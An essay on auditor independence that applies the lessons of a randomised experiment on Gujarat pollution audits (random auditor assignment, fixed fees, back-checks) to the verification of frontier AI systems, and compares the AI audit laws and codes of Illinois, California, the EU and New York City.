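The rules for financial auditors and certification bodies still let the audited company pay for the audit and, in most cases, influence who performs it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. They tested such a reform with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

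### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board can impose serious penalties, and in the year before the study it had utilities cut off at about one in ten of the plants.

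The scheme already had several protections that financial auditors would recognise. Auditors needed a certificate from the board, had to renew it every two years, and could lose it for filing false reports. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not stay with a plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work.

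Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the prices suggest they were right. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the existing system and randomly chose the other 233 for a reformed one, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

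- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
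- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average fee was still $900.

The colleges had certificates to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete for clients with the auditors they checked.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

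To test the existing system's accuracy, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants outside the reform, without warning the auditors. For particulates, the dust and soot in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

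The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to please a client would not make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that some auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure properly. The false reports therefore seem to have come from both rubber-stamping and a wish to please clients with dirty plants.

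The reform greatly reduced false reporting. The table shows how much higher the share of readings within the limit was in the auditors' reports than in the colleges'.

| Pollutants | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 percentage points | 5 points |
| Water | 27 points | 11 points |
| Air | 31 points | −3 points |

Across all pollutants, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed system than at other plants, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms volunteering for the reform. This also suggests that a regulator can't solve the problem just by certifying honest firms, because a firm's honesty depended on who paid it and who might check its work.

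About six months after the last audit, the researchers arranged a separate survey of pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Part of this difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

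The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because an accurate report gave a plant reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on it. The board threatened closure or ordered a disconnection in less than 10% of cases when it found a plant slightly over the limit, and in over 70% when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

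The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided the audit. In each group, about three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, sometimes because they claimed to be exempt.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Testing them separately would have needed many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

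The timing offers some evidence that the accuracy bonus worked. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other group, after falling during the first year. However, this comparison over time was not a randomised test, and something else that changed between the two years may explain the rise. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also had an effect of their own. Auditors working under the existing system reported more accurately when a college had recently re-measured one of their plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

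Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results. Taking proper measurements cost an auditor roughly $520 more per plant than inventing figures, while the reform raised the average fee by only about $420. An auditor who started measuring could easily have ended up slightly worse off.

More government inspections achieved less. In a parallel experiment, retired officials raised the number of inspections at each plant from about two to about four a year. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues reported that inspectors found more violations but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought the threat of punishment was still too remote, because several steps separated an inspection from a penalty.

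Duflo and colleagues recommended that the board assign auditors at random, fix their pay and hire outside experts to back-check their work. According to J-PAL, a research network that Duflo co-founded, the board made random assignment part of its audit scheme in 2015. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that its effects might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but the costs included only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

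### What back-checks do

Back-checks raise q, the probability that someone exposes a false pass. In the invented fee example, raising q from 5% to 20% increases the verifier's average cost of hiding a fault from $1 million to $4 million, well above the $1.5 million it can expect to lose by reporting the fault.

A higher q also makes it more worthwhile to look for faults. If looking costs $200,000, a verifier that cares only about money will look only if more than 20% of systems are faulty. Raising q to 20% lowers that threshold to 5%. If the other figures in the inspection game stay the same, the share of passed systems that are faulty falls from 14.9% to 3.6%.

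Checking only some systems a second time can achieve this. If a back-checker re-examines a fifth of all reports and finds 80% of the faults in them, it exposes a false pass 16% of the time. The existing 5% chance of exposure by other means brings the total to about 20%. If each re-examination costs as much as the original $500,000 audit, back-checks add an average of $100,000 per audit, or 20%, compared with 100% for checking every system twice.

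The calculation depends on exposure costing the verifier $20 million. If an overseer keeps the results of back-checks confidential, or if a small verifier can close and reopen under another name, that cost, L, could be much lower. At L = $5 million, raising q to 20% only brings the expected cost of hiding a fault back to $1 million. Whoever runs the back-checks therefore needs the power to publish the results, withhold payment or take away a verifier's accreditation.

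Back-checks deter habitual offenders best. If each false pass has a 16% chance of being exposed, a verifier that issues five has a 58% chance of being caught at least once. But frontier AI evaluators write so few reports that a random sample could miss the most important one.

A back-checker could instead re-examine a random part of every report. Suppose a report contains 100 test results and the evaluator invented 10 of them. If the back-checker repeats 20 at random, it has a 90% chance of including at least one invented result. If the evaluator invented only one, the chance is 20%, so this method is better at detecting widespread laziness than a single carefully chosen lie.

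Anyone back-checking an AI evaluation needs the same version of the model that the evaluator tested, so the developer has to keep a copy. The back-checker also has to allow for variation, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Pollution also varies from day to day, so the Gujarat bonus depended on an auditor's average accuracy over many readings. One mismatch proves very little, but if a model refuses dangerous requests 99% of the time in the evaluator's report and 80% in the back-check, the difference requires an explanation.

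### Applying the Gujarat reforms to frontier AI

An adaptation of the Gujarat system could require frontier developers to pay a levy into a common pool. An administrator would draw a qualified verifier at random for each audit and pay it a fixed fee from the pool. A developer would pay the same levy whether the report was harsh or favorable, and it could not dismiss the verifier. In the fee example, an honest verifier would no longer expect to lose $1.5 million, so even a 5% chance of exposure would make honesty more profitable.

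A developer could still offer a bribe. In the earlier collusion example, the verifier could receive up to $6 million of a side payment. Back-checks that raise q to 20% would offset $4 million of that, but the administrator would still have to offer a $2 million reward for reporting a fault or make secret payments harder.

One objection is that there are too few qualified verifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while frontier AI has a few dozen evaluators worldwide, and only some of them can perform any particular test. Suppose five organisations can assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and two of them do other business with the developer. The administrator can then draw from only three. The developer still can't choose or dismiss the verifier, but it can try to stay on good terms with all three.

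Guaranteed work at a fair price might attract more verifiers. Auditors in Gujarat volunteered for more work under the new system than the researchers had to give. A randomly assigned verifier could also stay for more than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as a verifier would at a frontier AI company.

Trade secrets are harder to protect if a developer can't choose who sees them. A verifier drawn at random may have recently worked for a competitor, and a back-check gives more people access. The back-checker could work on the developer's premises and use the same secure computers as the first verifier, so that no further copies leave the building. The administrator could also let the developer object to a verifier for a specific reason, such as a current contract with a rival. The developer should have to give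 a reason, because if it could freely strike two names from a list of five, it would presumably strike the two strictest.

The administrator might also be captured and send lenient verifiers to favoured companies. In Gujarat the researchers drew the names and raised the money, so the experiment shows how auditors behave under an honest administrator, but not whether a public agency would remain honest for decades. Holding the lottery in public would make such favouritism difficult, since anyone could check the draw. Pressure would then shift to the choice of which verifiers may enter, which requires judgement and is easier to manipulate.

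### Proposals for auditing AI companies

None of the main proposals for AI adopts the whole Gujarat package. Brundage and colleagues would improve the existing private market and add an overseer. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues would have public bodies perform the most sensitive tests. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han examined how a government should reward private regulators. A fourth approach, already on the market, links certification to insurance through a standard called AIUC-1.

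| Approach | Who appoints the verifier | Who pays | Who re-checks | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | The developer, on standard terms | Mainly the developer, unless a better model emerges | A nonprofit overseer with government-approved standards | On the government and the overseer's funders |
| Stein and colleagues | The state, for the most sensitive tests | The public | Legislatures and other public watchdogs | On the government of the day |
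| Bova and colleagues | The developer, from a licensed market | The developer, with government rewards | The government | On the government's ability to spot missed faults |
| AIUC-1 | The company seeking the certificate | That company | The standard's owner, which retests the product and accredits the auditors | On a business that also sells insurance |

#### An overseer for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

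Their proposed overseer, or "auditor of auditors", is a nonprofit modelled on the American audit inspectorate, the PCAOB. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. They want it to be able to change its methods as fast as the private sector does, which government departments often find difficult. An accreditation programme would award different levels of certificate and separate endorsements for specialities, so an auditor could qualify in cybersecurity without proving expertise in biology.

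But if the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, the overseer has to counteract a financial incentive that it can't remove. It would probably need to do its own back-checks, because an auditor that conceals a fault may still keep tidy files. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies to help fund independent studies of audit quality, alongside philanthropists, investors and insurers. Direct grants from AI companies would make those studies dependent on the companies whose auditors they assess. A compulsory levy would be safer, because no single company could withdraw its share. But the PCAOB is also funded by a levy, and recent changes to its leadership and budget show that political control can cast doubt on an overseer's results too.

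#### When public bodies should do the work

Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, mostly from high-risk industries, and concluded that the best way to divide work between public bodies and private auditors depends on what is being audited. They want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could examine a company's governance and security, and run tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

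Stein and colleagues argue for public testing because the risks are large, the information is sensitive and verifying developers' claims is expensive. A public body doesn't need a developer's business, and a developer may trust it more than a commercial verifier that could next work for a competitor. The drawback is that public testing needs many specialists. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, as nuclear safety and the regulation of medicines do.

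This position overlaps with that of Brundage and colleagues, since both groups want private auditors to do much of the work under public supervision. They differ most over the deepest tests. If governments can't hire enough people who understand frontier models, public testing will be slow and superficial. The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5 suggests that a government can recruit capable testers, but that those testers need a legal right of access.

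Public auditors have their own reasons to be lenient. A government may want its country's AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or may use their products itself. It may be reluctant to publish a finding that casts doubt on its earlier decision to approve a model. Its auditors could also become deferential to developers, as New York's bank examiners did to banks. One safeguard would be to let private auditors re-check some of the public body's tests, under the same secrecy rules, so that each developer faces two verifiers that depend on different people.

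#### Paying for vigilance

Bova and colleagues studied regulatory markets, a proposal in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies hire private regulators to show that the companies meet them. Their model uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. They compared two ways for the government to reward the regulators. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays a regulator regularly unless the government discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

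They found that bounties can easily backfire, because companies behave more safely when they know their regulator is good at its job. That regulator then has nothing to catch and earns no bounties.

In a hypothetical example, a private regulator checks ten systems a year and can spend $800,000 on better testing methods. If it does, the companies notice and submit only sound systems. If it doesn't, three of the ten systems they submit are faulty, and it catches one. With a bounty of $1 million per caught fault, the regulator loses $800,000 if it buys the better methods and earns $1 million if it doesn't, and doubling the bounty widens that gap.

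Suppose the government instead pays each regulator $3 million a year unless it discovers that the regulator missed a fault. The regulator with better methods keeps $2.2 million after its costs. The other has passed two faulty systems. If each fault has a 5% chance of being exposed, this regulator has a 90% chance of keeping its payment and earns $2.7 million on average, which is still more than the careful regulator earns. If back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 20% per fault, it earns only $1.9 million on average, and the better methods become more profitable. The vigilant incentive therefore works only if the government checks often enough.

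Tirole's model, in which the principal rewards a verifier for each reported fault, seems to support a bounty as a way to make a supervisor report proof that it already has. Bova and colleagues studied a different problem, which is how to motivate a regulator to become good at finding that proof. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat avoided the bounty's main weakness, because an auditor could also earn it by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

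The vigilant incentive also requires the government to decide which faults a regulator should have caught. Even a careful verifier misses some faults, and one that could lose a year's income for an honest mistake may refuse to examine difficult systems. The government would need enough expertise to tell whether a missed fault resulted from poor work or bad luck, which is another reason to have some public testers even in a mainly private system.

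### Linking certification to insurance

An insurer that covers an AI system loses money if the system fails, so it has a reason to want an accurate check. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built a business on this idea. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which addresses problems such as leaked data, unauthorised actions and attacks through hidden instructions.

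AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside auditor collects evidence and writes reports, according to Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor. The tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, and AIUC repeats them every quarter. Quarterly testing is a useful safeguard because an AI agent can change considerably between yearly audits. In February 2026 the voice technology company ElevenLabs became the first to adopt insurance backed by an AIUC-1 certificate, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026).

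*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an independent review, points out that AIUC writes the standard, performs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The company seeking the certificate picks its own auditor and decides which of its agents to submit, with which tools and data. The review compares the arrangement to companies paying for their own credit ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would bear losses on the agents they certify.

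This reply is more convincing the more of the loss AIUC would bear. As an invented example, suppose AIUC would earn $100,000 from certifying and insuring a faulty agent that has a 10% chance of causing an insured loss of $3 million. If AIUC bears the whole loss, certifying the agent costs it $300,000 on average, so it does better to refuse. If other insurers bear 90% of the loss, AIUC's average cost falls to $30,000, and certifying the agent is profitable. With these figures, AIUC does better to refuse only if it bears more than a third of the loss.

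In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC credits "leading insurers" with offering the policy, so other companies probably bear some of the risk. Those insurers rely on the certificates and have money at stake, and they can compare claims across many certified agents. They would learn from a rise in claims that the certificates were too easy to get, which an ordinary customer with a single report could never discover.

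A verifier that insures the systems it checks has less reason to worry about the worst harms, because a policy pays only for the losses it covers, and only up to a limit. An insurer with a $3 million limit loses the same amount whether an AI agent causes $3 million of damage or $3 billion. It therefore has a good reason to check whether a customer service agent gives wrong information about refunds, but much less reason to look for a small chance of catastrophe.

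Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments clarify which AI risks insurers may exclude and require frontier companies that want public contracts to carry explicit coverage. Two of the paper's contributors, one of them a co-founder, work for AIUC, which would benefit from this. The recommendation may still be right, but the paper says auditors should disclose ties like this.

In October 2026 the AICPA, an accounting body, joined the scheme by announcing a joint certification with AIUC. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 data security report with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot that should fully launch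 in early 2027.

If the scheme follows normal SOC 2 practice, the client will choose and pay the accountant, and other accounting firms will re-check the work through peer review. Accountants also answer to state boards that can take away their licences, so AIUC would no longer be the only body able to discipline an auditor. But accountants in the SOC 2 market are already under pressure to produce cheap, quick reports, and those working on a joint product could face the same pressure. The AICPA, which helps set ethical standards for accountants, would also have a commercial interest in the product's success.

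AIUC watches its auditors at work before it fully accredits them. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) gained full accreditation in November after AIUC observed its audit of Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. An auditor who knows the accreditor is watching will take care, so unannounced back-checks of finished audits would reveal more about how the auditor normally works.

Auditors may also come to depend on the products they certify. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced in May that its own agents had earned an AIUC-1 certificate, and a co-founder of AIUC added that Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits. An accounting firm that relies on this software every day would face an awkward choice if it audited Fieldguide and found a serious fault.

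AIUC could adopt much of the Gujarat system without a new law. It could collect a fixed fee from each company, draw the auditor at random from its accredited firms and pay other firms to back-check a fifth of the audits. But AIUC earns money from every certificate, so the insurers that bear most of the losses would be a better choice to run the draw and commission the back-checks.

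## What AI audit laws and codes require of verifiers

Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI verifiers but have adopted very little of the system that worked in Gujarat. Under nearly every law and code on AI auditing, the auditee still chooses and pays its verifier. The rules differ much more in which other ties they forbid, what the verifier may see, and what happens to a verifier that issues a false pass.

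### The laws and codes

Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier AI when its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have done so.

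California enacted two laws in September 2026, and neither requires any developer to be audited. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set requirements for "independent verification organizations", which developers may hire. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

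The European Union's AI Act relies on notified bodies, certification bodies that a national authority has approved. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body for medical devices when it approved PIP's quality system. Under the AI Act, notified bodies will mainly check some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products that already need an outside check. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, may check their own systems. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

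The AI Act does not itself require outside testing of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. However, developers can show that they comply with the act by signing a code of practice published in 2025, and signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test any of their models that pose systemic risks. A developer may skip the outside test if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. Evaluators are scarce enough that some developers may search in good faith and still not find one.

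Two older laws require audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires them for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Law or code | Who appoints and pays | Main ties forbidden | Access guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Pay that depends on the result; operational or management dependence | None |
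| California AB 1405 | The auditee | Any interest likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work | None, but the report must disclose gaps |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A financial interest of either party in the other; pay that depends on the result | All materials reasonably necessary |
| EU AI Act (notified bodies) | The developer, from an approved list | Consultancy; any part in designing, selling or using the systems | Training and test data; the model's parameters as a last resort |
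| EU code of practice | The developer appoints; payment is up to the parties | The evaluator must be independent | Adequate access to the model |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | Related services for a year before and after; more than 10 years in a row; pay that depends on the result | All relevant data and premises |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer or the software's vendor | Any part in making, selling or using the tool; employment; a financial interest | None |

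The same laws and codes differ even more in what happens after the audit. The last column leaves out ordinary claims for fraud, negligence or breach of contract, which remain possible everywhere.

| Law or code | What becomes public | Who checks the verifier | What a false report can cost the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No audit reports | The state agency | Its designation |
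| California AB 1405 | The auditor's details, but not its reports | The state agency, after a complaint | Its registration, and referral to the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | A summary and a redacted report | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| EU AI Act (notified bodies) | Details of most certificates, but not the reports | A national authority, and the European Commission if it has doubts | Its approval, and a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
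| EU code of practice | A summary of the developer's own report, where necessary | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| EU Digital Services Act | The report, with redactions | Nobody directly | Nothing specified |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A summary of the results | Nobody | Nothing specified |

### Choosing and paying the verifier

Several of these laws and codes forbid fees that depend on the result. This stops developers from paying more for a favourable report, but the threat of dismissal still puts pressure on auditors. In Illinois, a developer that dislikes its auditor's report can hire another auditor the following year, and the act doesn't require it to explain why. Lawmakers could have reduced this pressure considerably, without going as far as random assignment, by fixing the auditor's appointment for several years or requiring developers to explain a change publicly.

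Unlike the accountants' code, none of these laws and codes limits the share of a verifier's income that may come from one client. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether financial relationships affect a verifier's judgement, but the verifier may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses. A verifier could earn all its income from one developer at market rates, and the agency would have to decide whether this was acceptable.

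The AI Act deals better with opinion shopping. A developer that asks a notified body to approve its quality system must declare that it has not made the same application to another. A notified body that refuses approval must tell the others. A developer could still approach a second body after a refusal, but that body would know about it. Neither Illinois nor California has a similar rule.

The AI Act also prevents developers from choosing their own verifier when a biometric system that needs an outside check is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. A public authority acts as the notified body instead. Stein and colleagues similarly propose that public bodies perform the most sensitive tests.

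### Ties and job offers

Illinois bans a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but does not define the term. Shares would clearly count, but a joint marketing business, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, or valuable free computing credits might not. AB 1405 covers any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, so a firm in Accenture's position would find it much harder to argue that its partnership fell outside the rule.

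Before passing its AI auditor bill, California weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with auditees. The version in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) would have barred auditors from working for an auditee for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bans individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the auditee only while the audit lasts. An auditor who hopes for a job at an AI company can therefore write a lenient report and apply once the audit ends. The law still bars people from auditing work in which they had an important role during the previous 12 months.

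The 2025 version also expressly forbade auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The enacted law omits that sentence, although a deliberate lie would still breach the auditor's duty under it to exercise objective and impartial judgement.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's rules. This spares them from following two overlapping sets of rules, and the profession's rules are more detailed. But those rules already applied to the low-cost SOC 2 market, where some accountants allegedly signed reports without doing the tests. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates under its own procedures.

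### What verifiers may see and publish

The Illinois act gives auditors the right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect valuable secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to show someone rechecking the audit how it reached its conclusion.

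The audit's scope is also narrow. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which centre on the developer's own plan, so a developer could receive a good report by following a weak plan. The plan must at least describe how the company uses outside assessors to examine catastrophic risks, and the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail. The audit could therefore reveal that a company had skipped its own tests. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors was due to check for this.

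The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises companies on AI rules, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

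The auditor has no right under the act to object publicly to a redaction, and the developer may impose confidentiality requirements. Anthropic, by contrast, lets METR dispute redactions publicly. In June 2026, Anthropic also proposed stronger rules for everyone. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which an evaluator would review the developer's risk report, say whether its redactions were appropriate and publish any disagreement with its main conclusions. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. Anthropic's own first-tier evaluators, however, need approval to publish.

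AB 1405 doesn't require publication. The auditor gives its report to the auditee, which may keep it private. But the report must list anything within the agreed scope that the auditor did not assess, along with material gaps in its evidence or access. These disclosures are valuable to any relying party that sees the report. Applied to SecureBio's work on Astra, the rule could have required a note that four days were too few to assess particular risks.

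Companies have legal reasons to avoid frank reports. The law firm Cooley, which advises AI developers, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and recommends reviewing the role of legal privilege in audits. Companies are entitled to use privilege, which can keep lawyers' advice confidential. But if a company routes much of its evidence through its lawyers, an auditor may have to judge its safety controls from the remaining evidence.

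### Who checks the verifiers

SB 813 gives the state agency the broadest grounds for removing a verifier. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take into account conflicts of interest, poor records and material misrepresentations in audit reports. Designated organisations must also report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. But developers need not use designated organisations, so a strict agency might drive developers to verifiers without a designation.

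The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version of SB 813 in which certification created a presumption that the developer was not liable for harm. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but by the logic of Tirole's model it would also have increased the bribe they could afford for a false pass. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case.

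SB 813 also requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, and rivals may object to a rule written to suit one company. But all the companies might prefer easy requirements. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if the requirements have become too lenient.

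Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint, but it has no duty to inspect auditors regularly or re-check a random sample of their work. Such checks would be possible, because auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years.

Complaints are a poor way to find false passes, because an auditee with a favourable report has no reason to complain and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to report a false pass, so AB 1405 protects employees who report their employer's violations, even if a contract forbids such reports. Industry groups opposed the 2025 version, arguing that existing law already protected whistleblowers and that a second scheme would confuse workers. The protection may duplicate existing law, but it matters more in a system that depends so heavily on complaints.

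The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, objected more broadly that AI auditing was immature. It told the Judiciary Committee that the field lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources. The shortage of qualified auditors is a serious reason to introduce compulsory audits slowly. The lack of a framework for conduct is a weaker objection to AB 1405, since the bill was meant to create one.

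The registry's fees could also make the shortage worse. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could keep out small nonprofits. The fees cannot exceed the cost of running the system, but the state could set them lower and pay the rest.

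Illinois has no regulator for AI auditors. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act sets penalties for developers that fail to have an audit but none for auditors that perform a bad one. The largest penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the act covers.

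The AI Act is the only one of these instruments that sets fines for verifiers, but the fines may be too low to deter small firms. The maximum is normally the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two. A notified body with €20 million in turnover would risk at most €600,000. At a 5% chance of exposure (q), its expected loss would be €30,000, far less than the $1.5 million that the verifier in the baseline example expected to lose by being honest. A certification company with €2 billion in turnover would risk up to €60 million, an expected loss of €3 million. Losing its approval would probably deter the small body much more than the fine.

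### What happened in New York City

Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of a hiring tool within the year before an employer uses it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

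Enforcement began in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly published one. They found only 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the use of such tools.

We can't conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law, because some may not have used hiring software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if the software's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide this themselves. An employer that lets a manager make the final choice can often argue that its tool is exempt. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights campaign group, cites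 the law as an example of audit rules that appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The centre warns that badly designed audits can protect AI companies more than the public.

Employers with poor results also had good reason to publish nothing unless they expected the city to investigate. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use counts as a separate violation. Publishing a ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

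New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the first two years of enforcement. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. A developer can't easily dispute its revenue or the computing power it used for training, and the few companies above the thresholds are well known, so officials will notice if one of them publishes no report. Bad reports are much harder to spot, and nobody in Illinois has the job of repeating an auditor's work the way the comptroller's staff repeated the city's review.

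### What happened under the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and platforms must let auditors examine their data, visit their premises and question their staff. The first 19 services came under these rules in 2023, and their audit reports became public in late 2024.

Most of those services hired a Big Four accounting firm. EY, which already audited the accounts of Meta and Google's parent company, also audited both companies' services under the act. The act allows this because it restricts an auditor's other work for a company only when that work relates to the subject of the audit. EY's knowledge of the companies may have helped, but a harsh report could have put a much larger business relationship at risk.

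Auditors also had few settled standards to apply. The act requires platforms to reduce serious risks through measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Platforms must give the auditor the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. An auditor can reject those benchmarks, but must then justify alternatives to a client with far more experience of running the service. Using the platform's benchmarks can lead to correlated error, because the platform and its auditor may both overlook whatever the benchmarks leave out.

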